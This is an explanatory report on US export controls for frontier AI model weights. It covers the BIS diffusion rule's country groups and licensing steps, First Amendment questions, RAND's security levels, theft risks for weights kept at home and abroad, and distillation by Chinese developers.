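Foreign releases became more important as Chinese developers improved. On June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT License and advertised it as available across borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An opinion piece in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, describes these releases as the market's response to the restrictions.

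As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. If the lag is six months, a government that steals the closed weights gains about six months. Keeping the weights safe for that long may still be worthwhile. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for instance, defenders could use the time to fix them. But the benefit shrinks as the gap closes, while the burden of licensing stays much the same.

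Under Note 2, the release of a strong enough Chinese open model would also have weakened the US control, which gave a foreign competitor some influence over US export policy. This was a smaller concern because the release would already have given everyone a model of that ability. The greater danger was that officials would overestimate the open model and lift controls on closed models that were better in important ways.

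### Benchmarks and the 2026 testing framework

An aggregate of benchmarks can hide a dangerous strength. Suppose officials average the scores from ten tests, one of which measures hacking. An open model scores 71 on all ten. A closed model scores 68 on nine of them and 95 on hacking, for an average of 70.7. The open model would rank as slightly more advanced, even though the closed one is much better at hacking. Developers can also train their models on material that resembles popular tests, which raises the scores more than the underlying ability.

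An average of several test scores is harder to inflate than a single score, and companies can check it for themselves. But BIS controlled weights because of particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons, so tests of those abilities would have served it better than general ones.

In August 2026, the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release that came closer to that approach. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework calls for developers of closed American models to submit them to the government if benchmarks show state-of-the-art hacking ability. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and the White House might disagree about which models meet that description. Deciding which models to cover therefore remains difficult even with a narrower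 test.

Ramkumar also reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt, as does *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). No official text confirms this, because the White House has not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The exemption may not have lasted. On August 13, about a week after the first reports, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to bring powerful open models into the framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to the public.

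Exempting open models from testing is harder to defend than exempting them from export licensing. BIS had a practical reason not to control published weights, since licensing can't restrict a file that anyone can already download. But testing before release finds problems while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can add safeguards or shut off access later.

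A writer in Tech Policy Press likewise sees no reason to excuse open models from duties to reduce risk, but agrees with the industry that banning them would be a terrible idea. The industry had campaigned against some officials' suggestion to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's.

### Free speech

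If the government did require a license to publish weights, the requirement could also be challenged under the First Amendment. Courts call a requirement to get permission before publishing a "prior restraint", and they presume that such restraints on speech are unconstitutional. That presumption would apply only if weights count as speech, which no court has settled.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he had written. As Lawfare recounts in a 2024 article, export rules required him to ask the State Department for permission, which it refused for both his academic paper and his source code. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the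 government relaxed its encryption rules before the court ruled again.

The article distinguishes weights from Bernstein's code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read and can use it to explain an idea. Weights are billions of numbers that a training algorithm produced, and they function as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because of what they do, regardless of what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. On this view, weights resemble the firearm files that remain under export control after publication.

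By contrast, another Lawfare article treats large language models as pure speech because developers train them on text and they produce text. Under that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The argument seems stronger for a model's outputs than for its weights, a file of numbers that nobody can read. It also fits language models better than, for instance, models that design proteins.

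In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unresolved but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. For licenses to publish speech, courts have generally required clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and have made the government justify any refusal. Including these protections from the start would be less disruptive than having a court strike down the system after companies had organized their work around it.

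The diffusion rule mostly avoided the free speech problem by not restricting the publication of weights. A company that sends a closed model's weights to its own data center or to a paying customer is not addressing the public, so it has a much weaker claim to be speaking. But the rule's licensing process would have been a poor template for regulating open weights, because for most destinations BIS applied a presumption of denial, and the applicant had to show why it should be allowed to send the weights.

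## Deciding who may receive the weights: licenses and country groups

BIS required a license to send the weights of any closed model above the threshold to any country, including close allies such as Canada. It exempted most transfers to American and allied companies, but by default it would deny licenses for nearly everyone else. A company's treatment depended mainly on where it and its owners had their headquarters, and less on where it would keep the weights.

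### The country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 18 partner destinations alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The arms-embargoed destinations are Macau and the countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Every other country belongs to a middle group, which includes Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Israel and Poland. Journalists and officials often call the partners Tier 1, the middle group Tier 2 and the arms-embargoed destinations Tier 3, but the rule does not use these names.

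BIS gave two criteria for choosing partners. The government must have taken measures to prevent diversion, which is the onward transfer of technology to someone the United States would have refused. The country must also have an "ecosystem" that encourages firms to use advanced AI in suitable ways. The preamble's discussion of chips defines these as uses that advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies, while its discussion of weights defines them as uses that may bring significant economic benefits. A rich, neutral country such as Switzerland would find the economic definition much easier to meet.

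The rule contains no assessment of individual countries, so a government left off the list could not tell which criterion it had failed. BIS also created a second list, empty at first, for countries that gave the US government assurances about protecting chips. A place on that list would only have raised a country's chip quota, without making its companies eligible to receive weights.

### One transfer, step by step

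Suppose an exporter has established that a model falls under ECCN 4E091 and wants to send the weights to a particular recipient. It would have gone through four steps:

1. **Location.** If the recipient is in an arms-embargoed destination, no license exception is available and the exporter must apply for a license. If the recipient is anywhere else, the exporter goes on to the next step.
2. **Headquarters.** The exporter checks where the recipient has its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its own. If either is outside the United States and the partner destinations, the exporter must apply for a license.
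3. **License Exception AIA.** If the recipient passes both tests, the exporter can use the exception, provided that the facility storing the weights meets BIS's security conditions. It then needs no license.
4. **License review.** If the exception is not available, the exporter applies. BIS presumes denial when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the partner destinations. For other recipients the rule is inconsistent.

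The headquarters test was stricter than the location test, which let an American company keep weights in most of the world. A company that failed the headquarters test could not qualify by moving the weights somewhere safer, so an Emirati company could not use the exception even for a well-guarded data center in Ireland. BIS had seen Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and a test based only on location would have let them obtain weights the same way.

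The headquarters test is unclear when a company and its ultimate parent are based in different country groups. A Paris company with a Swiss parent, for example, seems to qualify through its own headquarters, because the regulation opens the exception to entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in a partner destination. But the preamble excludes any recipient whose ultimate parent is based outside those destinations. The steps above use this stricter reading because it better fits BIS's concern about subsidiaries, and a cautious exporter would have followed it.

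The exception also required less paperwork for weights than for chips. A company receiving chips under it had to certify how it would use them, and for large orders BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. The regulation required no such certificate for weights. Although BIS considered even a single diversion of weights an extreme risk, an American laboratory could have copied its best model to the Emirates without telling the agency, as long as it kept records and met the security conditions.

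### Employees

The exemption from deemed export licensing for staff of American and partner companies applied only to "permanent regular employees". In export law, this term covers people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who work only for the company. A Brazilian student on a three-month internship would not have qualified. The preamble, however, describes the exemption as if it applied to all employees.

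The exemption had no nationality limit, although BIS left in place a separate antiterrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could have worked on the weights without a license under this control, but the laboratory would have needed one to send the file to a Brazilian hospital. The two cases differ because an employer can supervise its staff and limit what they copy, but has little control over a customer that holds the whole file. The exemption left employers to manage the risk of theft by insiders, with help from the staff vetting required at some facilities.

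### Weights trained abroad

The foreign direct product rule covered large closed models trained abroad on controlled chips or servers, wherever the weights were going. The chips did not have to come from the United States. Suppose a factory in Taiwan used American technology to make advanced chips, and a laboratory in France bought them to train a large closed model. US law would have applied to the chips because of the technology used to make them, and to the weights because of the chips used to train the model.

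BIS also anticipated attempts to escape US jurisdiction by modifying the weights after training. The weights stayed subject to US law even if the laboratory fine-tuned them on chips that BIS did not control, or quantized them (stored each weight with fewer bits to shrink the file).

This jurisdiction also covered transfers within allied countries. If the French laboratory had kept the weights on its own servers in Paris, it would not have needed a license. But giving them to another company in Paris would have been an in-country transfer, which required a license or an exception. To use License Exception AIA, the recipient would have had to store the weights in a facility that met American security conditions. The French government would have had no say, even though both companies, the model and the data centers were in France.

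Enforcing the rule would have been difficult because BIS cannot easily see a file move between two foreign companies or check how many operations a foreign laboratory used to train a model. Its main leverage would have been indirect, since a laboratory caught ignoring the rule could lose access to the chips it needed for its next model.

### Cloud providers and red flag 28

Foreign companies can train a model without owning chips by renting a cluster from an American cloud provider, and then take the weights with them. BIS addressed this in red flag 28, which it added to its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a warning sign that should make a company ask questions before it goes ahead. A company that ignores one risks being treated as if it had known about a later violation.

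Suppose a Brazilian company's Texas subsidiary rents a cluster in Virginia to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The provider gives the finished weights to the subsidiary. The file has not left the country, so the handover would not ordinarily require a license. But the subsidiary could send a copy to São Paulo within hours, and that export would require one.

Under red flag 28, the provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise aid and abet a violation. The preamble discusses American subsidiaries of foreign companies, as in this example, but the red flag covers any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the partner destinations.

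The guidance did not forbid the training, and it relied on the customer to answer honestly. Cloud companies that joined BIS's scheme for approved data centers accepted a stricter condition. They needed BIS's permission to train such a model for a company from outside the partner destinations, even on servers in the United States.

### Five cases

The following cases all involve a closed model above the threshold.

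| Case | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| An American laboratory stores its weights in Ireland | No license needed, if the facility meets the security conditions |
| The same laboratory stores them in its own data center in the United Arab Emirates | No license needed, on the same conditions |
| A Brazilian company wants to hold the weights in Brazil | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
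| A French company moves weights that it trained on US-controlled chips to Switzerland | No license needed for its own secure facility; presumption of denial if a Swiss company receives them |
| A user in India sends requests to the model through an API | No export of the weights, so no license |

Under the exception, an American laboratory would have faced the same rules for sending weights to Ireland, a partner country, as to the United Arab Emirates, which was not a partner. BIS's overview of the strategy described secure storage as a safeguard for destinations with a heightened risk of diversion. But the regulation applied the security conditions to all weights sent under the exception, so the Irish data center would have had to meet them too.

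The Emirati case also depends on who can read the weights. If an Emirati company operated the data center and its staff could copy the weights, BIS could have treated that company as a recipient, and the company would then have failed the headquarters test. An American laboratory renting space abroad would have needed to prevent the data center's operator from accessing its servers, physically or electronically.

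The Brazilian company had no other way to qualify. It could apply for approved data center status and receive more chips, but that status did not let it hold controlled weights, because approved data centers outside the partner destinations could store them only in facilities owned or operated by companies from the United States or a partner. The company could still apply for an individual license and try to overcome the presumption by showing that it was secure and unlikely to pass the weights on, though BIS gave no examples of what would be enough.

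In the French case, moving the weights to Switzerland is a reexport under US law even if no American company takes part. The French company benefits from France's place on the partner list in every destination except those under arms embargo. A Swiss pharmaceutical company that wanted to run the same model on its own servers would have faced a presumption of denial.

### Access without the file

As the Indian user in the last case illustrates, BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs in any country. A company in the middle group could build products on the most advanced American models, as long as the weights stayed with the developer or another permitted holder. BIS told approved data centers that they could offer API access and rent out chips for running models, unless the government introduced equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Limits on users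 in places such as China had to come from other laws or from the developers' own policies.

BIS focused on the weights because a developer keeps some control over a model it runs itself. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close an account or improve its safeguards after discovering a problem. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved. Restricting the weights while allowing API access is therefore a sensible compromise.

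The disadvantage of API access for the customer is dependence on the provider. The Swiss pharmaceutical company would have to send its data to somebody else's servers, and it would lose the model if the provider withdrew it. The Polish Institute of International Affairs raised a similar concern about whole countries in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, which warns that countries in the middle group might have to import the most advanced models. API access would not satisfy a government that wanted its companies to build frontier AI rather than just use it.

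### Where the rule disagrees with itself

The preamble contradicts itself on how BIS would review license applications. In explaining its reasons for the control, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving the weights of the most advanced models. A page later, in describing the control, it said it would presume approval for partner destinations. The regulation presumes denial only when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the partner destinations, and sets no presumption for other recipients.

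This matters for companies that pass the headquarters test but cannot use License Exception AIA, for instance because their data center fails one of the security conditions. Suppose an American laboratory applies for a license to use such a data center:

| Part of the rule | Data center in Ireland | Data center in the Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, reasons for the control | Denial | Denial |
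| Preamble, description of the control | Approval | Denial |
| Regulation | No stated presumption | No stated presumption |

The two answers for the Emirates in the lower rows differ because the preamble describes a rule based on the destination, while the regulation itself goes by where the recipient is headquartered. Read literally, the regulation also has no presumption of denial for an American company that wants to keep weights in its own office in China. BIS surely did not intend to make that easier than a sale to a Brazilian company, and it could still have refused the license.

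The provision on foreign-trained weights almost certainly contains a drafting error. It refers exporters to the licensing policy for chips, under which BIS presumes approval for the middle group until a country has used up its quota. That quota is measured in computing power, which makes no sense for a file of weights, and the preamble applies the same review policy to foreign and American weights. BIS would probably have corrected problems like this through guidance or an amendment if it had enforced the rule.

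### Objections from governments

Foreign governments objected mainly to the limits on chips. But BIS used the same list of partners for weights, and treated companies outside it more harshly than it did for chips. A company in the middle group could expect BIS to approve chips up to a quota but to refuse weights. Governments probably paid less attention to the limits on weights because few of their companies were trying to buy the weights of frontier models, which developers rarely sell.

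The European Union objected that the list divided its members, since it included only 10 of the 27 as partners. The other 17 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal, Cyprus, Malta, the three Baltic states, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania and Bulgaria. Two senior members of the European Commission responded on January 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the rule. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that selling advanced chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

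Members of the European Parliament made the legal argument in a question to the Commission, which they debated on February 11. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that they considered the division a significant challenge to the EU's single market and a danger to its common approach to AI. In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers likewise warned of artificial divisions in the market and damage to their countries' AI industries, and offered to work with Washington on a solution.

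Poland objected most bluntly. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that on January 15 Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said the United States should treat all EU countries alike. He complained that Washington had not informed Poland in advance and did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that his deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said Poland was using less than 10% of its new chip limit, so the rule would not halt the country's AI development that year or the next, but that it would be a problem in the long term.

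Switzerland was not a partner, and in late January its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a Swiss newspaper that the categories were difficult to understand. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* quotes him asking whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow development in Switzerland. By April, the Swiss government had hired the Washington lobbying firm Akin Gump, Swissinfo reported.

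In Israel, the concern was partly military. At a parliamentary hearing on January 15, Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, the Defense Ministry's head of AI, said the ministry was already bringing chip purchases forward. "We are gradually losing our security independence," he said, according to Calcalist. Ynet's *Left out of the future* reports that the committee's chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, took the list as a signal that Washington did not consider Israel aligned with its vision for AI.

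On February 7, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Lutnick made no promises. A senior official told Israeli media that the United States could not make exceptions at that point because the security issue was too important, The Jerusalem Post reported.

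India responded more calmly. Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025) reported on January 16 that the government was still assessing the effects. An Indian official said that the rule was "not an immediate crisis" and that the government would raise it through an existing technology partnership with Washington, according to Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*. By April, the predominant view in India was that the rule would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Both were goals of an initiative between the two governments, so the rule worked against another part of US policy.

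### The case for sorting countries by diversion risk

Defenders of the country groups could point to the Chinese companies that had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Fortune (2025) describes the rule as largely an attempt to close such loopholes. On this view, a country's place in the middle group depends on whether its government can stop technology from being passed on to other countries, not on whether it is friendly. An ally with few controls on civilian technology may be unable to do so.

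Israel is a close American ally, but Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Washington still wanted it to expand its export controls and supervise foreign investment more strictly, particularly from China. These demands fit BIS's criterion about preventing diversion. They also suggest that the list gave Washington some leverage, since countries could hope for better treatment if they tightened their controls.

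BIS saw some risk in every country. It wrote that theft or diversion could happen even when the recipient was an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls. It meant the groups to reflect degrees of risk, with fewer obstacles where the risk was lower. A published list is also practical, because an exporter can look up a country much more easily than it can investigate a foreign government's enforcement record.

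The argument is weaker for the division of the EU. All members apply the same EU regulation on exports of goods and technology with military uses, so differences in law cannot be the reason Germany was a partner and Austria was not. National authorities enforce the regulation, and some may do so better than others, but BIS published no evidence of this. The division is also hard to maintain for chips, because the single market lets most goods covered by the regulation move between member states without a license.

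Sorting by country also does less to protect weights than it does to protect chips. Smuggled chips must pass through ports and customs, where a competent government can find them. Someone who steals weights needs access to a server, so the security of the data center and the reliability of its staff matter more than the country's customs service. Where a company is headquartered still matters, because its government may be able to force it to hand over the weights. But this is a reason to examine that government's powers and its ties to China, which BIS's published criteria covered only indirectly.

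The presumption of denial is harder to defend than the license requirement. Case-by-case review would also have let officials examine each recipient's security and the risk of diversion, which was BIS's justification for the presumption. The presumption mainly matters when the evidence is unclear, and BIS had good reason to be cautious in those cases because a leak can't be undone. But it could have promised case-by-case review to companies in the middle group that met the same security conditions as American companies. That would have given a Brazilian or Swiss company a reason to invest in protecting the weights, while leaving BIS free to refuse a license.

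## Keeping exported weights from being stolen

License Exception AIA let American and partner companies store controlled weights in most of the world, but only at sites that met BIS's security conditions. Those conditions would probably have stopped most criminals and made theft by employees harder, but security experts think stopping a well-resourced intelligence service takes more. The conditions also did not apply to the copies that laboratories kept in the United States.

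### Why one theft is enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions because of the risk that a single leaked copy could spread and become impossible to recover. It gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and could then permanently use all of the model's capabilities.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for a thief to run GPT-4 for more than 15 trillion tokens.

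Citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted them online within about two weeks. In January 2024, Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, which supports BIS's decision to look closely at recipients.

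These leaks also show that a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, even though the file keeps working indefinitely. Within months of the LLaMA leak, people could freely download stronger models. The fact that a theft can't be undone matters most when the model has an ability that stays dangerous even after better models appear, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

### What a storage site had to do

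BIS took the conditions from its guidelines for approved data centers. Under the exception, any site that stored controlled weights had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of those guidelines, even if its owner had never applied for approval. Because BIS wrote the guidelines for companies that import chips, a few duties had little to do with weights, such as having procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

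Paragraph 14 covers the building and basic computer security. The site had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security program for cloud services, and nine further controls from a federal catalogue, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which people try to get into the building. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol or an alarm system around its perimeter with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year, and the company had to make the certificate available to BIS.

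Paragraph 15, which covered AI systems specifically, required the site to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely and to keep logs of how people used its models. The company had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organization used. It also had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and limit the connection to that speed.

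If a connection was still fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API that it had reviewed and secured against extraction. To see what this means in practice, take the 800-gigabyte file of a model with 400 billion weights. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the critical rate is

(8 × 10^11 bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 51,000 bytes per second.

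At about four bytes of text per token, that is nearly 13,000 tokens per second. A data center that runs a popular chatbot would produce far more text, so a rate limit alone could not protect its weights. The security of the API would matter more. The limit is more useful for connections that need little data. If a company capped an engineer's maintenance connection at 10,000 bytes per second, copying the file through it would take about two and a half years. Even if a thief first shrank the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, copying would take more than seven months.

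Paragraph 18 required the company to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. For people allowed in without an escort, the company had to check sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in an arms-embargoed destination. If someone had worked for a company headquartered in such a destination, it had to do additional vetting for continuing ties. BIS did not say whether a former lecturer at a public university in Shanghai would count as a former government employee.

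The company also needed an insider-threat program to detect employees and contractors who might misuse their access. Such a program may matter more than vetting new staff. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. He joined Google in 2019 and, according to the indictment, began copying files three years later, so a check at hiring might have found nothing.

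Like the license requirement, the guidelines did not prevent a company from publishing its weights intentionally.

### The later compliance date

Companies had until January 15, 2026 to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months longer than for most of the rule. BIS said it was delaying compliance in general to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it, but it did not explain the extra eight months. Companies probably got the extra time because a site might need new equipment, more staff and an outside assessor's certificate.

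During those eight months, a laboratory could apparently have used the exception to send weights to a site that did not yet meet the conditions. That would have been a significant gap in a policy based on the danger of a single theft, but it had no practical effect because BIS did not enforce the rule.

### RAND's five security levels

The RAND study introduced the scale that many people now use to discuss the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior employees of frontier AI companies, including 8 who worked in information security, and 6 were government information security specialists. The others were security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier laboratories, and specialists in insider threats.

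The researchers first divided attackers into five categories by resources and skill. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. They included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it against real systems, or if several experts testified that somebody had. They also included a few newer methods that most of the experts who commented considered likely.

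With the experts' help, RAND scored each method from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it was for each category of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary protections. It used the scores to assign defenses to levels. For example, if a method scores 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates but 3 for state hackers, the defense against it belongs in level 4, the lowest level that has to withstand state hackers. RAND found eight methods that were likely infeasible for everyone except state-level attackers.

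| Level | Attacks the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and indiscriminate attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers, of a kind the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year |
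| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels are useful because they let a company say which attackers it can keep out, which a list of security products does not. But they rest on expert judgment, and the scores roughly summarize the experts' opinions rather than average them. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, so the levels are least certain for state attackers, who matter most for national security.

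RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It described its lists of defenses as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### How closely the rule follows RAND

BIS did not mention RAND in the rule's preamble or in the security paragraphs, and it did not use the five levels. Several of its conditions nevertheless resemble measures that RAND recommends:

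| BIS condition | Closest RAND measure | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that no other organization uses | Devices dedicated to weights and related security data | SL3 |
| A narrow, reviewed API for fast connections | Simple software interfaces that make copying harder | SL3 |
| An insider threat program | An insider threat program | SL3 |
| FedRAMP High and other federal controls | A related federal standard for protecting sensitive information | SL3 |
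| Monitored limits on output rates | Limits on output rates, enforced by hardware | SL4 |

BIS's condition on devices was weaker than RAND's, because it would have let a company run its other software on the machines that held the weights. RAND's third level also includes two independent layers of security and repeated test attacks by an elite outside team, neither of which BIS stated in the three paragraphs.

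For the fourth level (SL4), RAND adds confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, and specialized hardware for every external connection. BIS did not explicitly require these either. It addressed some of these protections indirectly, because the National Security Agency guidance recommends isolating stored weights and, where feasible, protecting them with hardware. BIS's conditions come closest to SL3, with one important idea from SL4.

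The documents do not show that BIS took any of this from RAND, since both relied on existing government security standards. The limit on output rates is the best evidence of a connection, because it makes sense mainly for very large files such as weights. RAND also thanks Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser in the Biden administration, for contributing to the study. This suggests that people in the White House knew the work, but not that they used it to write the rule.

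The security conditions did not match the threat very well. BIS wanted to keep advanced models away from China and other arms-embargoed countries, whose best hackers belong in RAND's top two categories of attacker. A site at SL3 could not reliably keep those hackers out.

RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of acting against targets on their own soil. Its list of attack methods includes a military takeover of the site, which guard patrols could not stop. BIS nevertheless applied the same three paragraphs of requirements wherever a company used the exception.

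BIS could reply that a stricter standard would have amounted to a ban on storing weights abroad, which it had decided against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) presents only the first revision of a standard for the highest level, at which data centers could plausibly withstand the most capable states. BIS could have reasonably compromised by requiring SL3 at first and announcing a date for SL4, but it set no such schedule.

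### How well laboratories protect their weights

Some AI companies voluntarily adopted similar ideas. Google DeepMind referred to RAND's levels in the security recommendations of its February 2025 safety framework. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, and that two people had to authorize access to them. The first measure uses the same principle as BIS's limit on output rates.

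More recent evidence suggests that the leading laboratories are still at about the third level (SL3). According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting on December 4, 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed both below SL3.

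Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outsider cannot see most of a company's defenses, which is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but it casts little doubt on the broader conclusion because Anthropic had reached a similar one itself. According to Faisal, the company called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 in an August 2026 risk report. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could meet that standard.

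The small number of publicly known thefts is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. These attackers often remain in a system for years before anyone notices, so a laboratory may not know whether it still has the only copy of its weights.

### The copies kept at home

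If laboratories' security in the United States is no better than SL3, a license condition on foreign storage seems to protect the wrong place. A laboratory that kept all its weights in Oregon would not have needed the exception, so BIS's security conditions would not have applied to it. For a laboratory that also stored weights abroad, the conditions might have made the foreign copy more secure than the domestic one, and a thief would then have targeted the domestic copy.

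Every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. RAND lists exploiting less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 methods of stealing weights. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a laboratory's copy in the United States. The table shows their yearly chance of getting at least one copy if the laboratory also stores the weights abroad, where the risk at each site is either 5% or, with strict security, 1%.

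| Where the laboratory keeps the weights | 5% risk at each foreign site | 1% risk at each foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| At home only | 5% | 5% |
| At home and at one foreign site | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| At home and at three foreign sites | 18.5% | 7.8% |

In this example, strict conditions abroad prevent most of the risk added by foreign sites, and they matter more as the number of sites grows. But they cannot reduce the total below the 5% risk at home. If the laboratory also cut the risk at home to 1%, the total with three foreign sites would fall from 7.8% to 3.9%.

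The calculation assumes that a break-in at one site does not make it easier to break into another. If the same employees can log in to every site, an attacker who takes over one account may be able to reach all the copies. Guards and windowless rooms abroad would then help much less.

BIS also concentrated on foreign sites because it controls exports, and a company that moves a file between two of its own American data centers is not exporting anything. Rules for domestic storage would need a different legal basis. Faisal reports that Neuberger, who has since left government, thinks the laboratories could do much more to protect their systems and that the government should require them to. The case for such a requirement is stronger than for the export condition alone, because the requirement would protect every laboratory's copies.

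### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its 38 methods, though it requires no break-in. Because BIS placed no new restrictions on API access, a Chinese company that distilled an American model might have violated the provider's terms of service without violating the diffusion rule.

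In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax. In September, three US federal agencies accused six companies based in China of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

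The amount of data involved suggests that distillation works less well than theft, so the weights are still worth guarding. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That much data can be very useful for teaching an existing model to reason or write code. Unlike someone who steals the weights, though, the developer still needs its own base model and the chips to train it.

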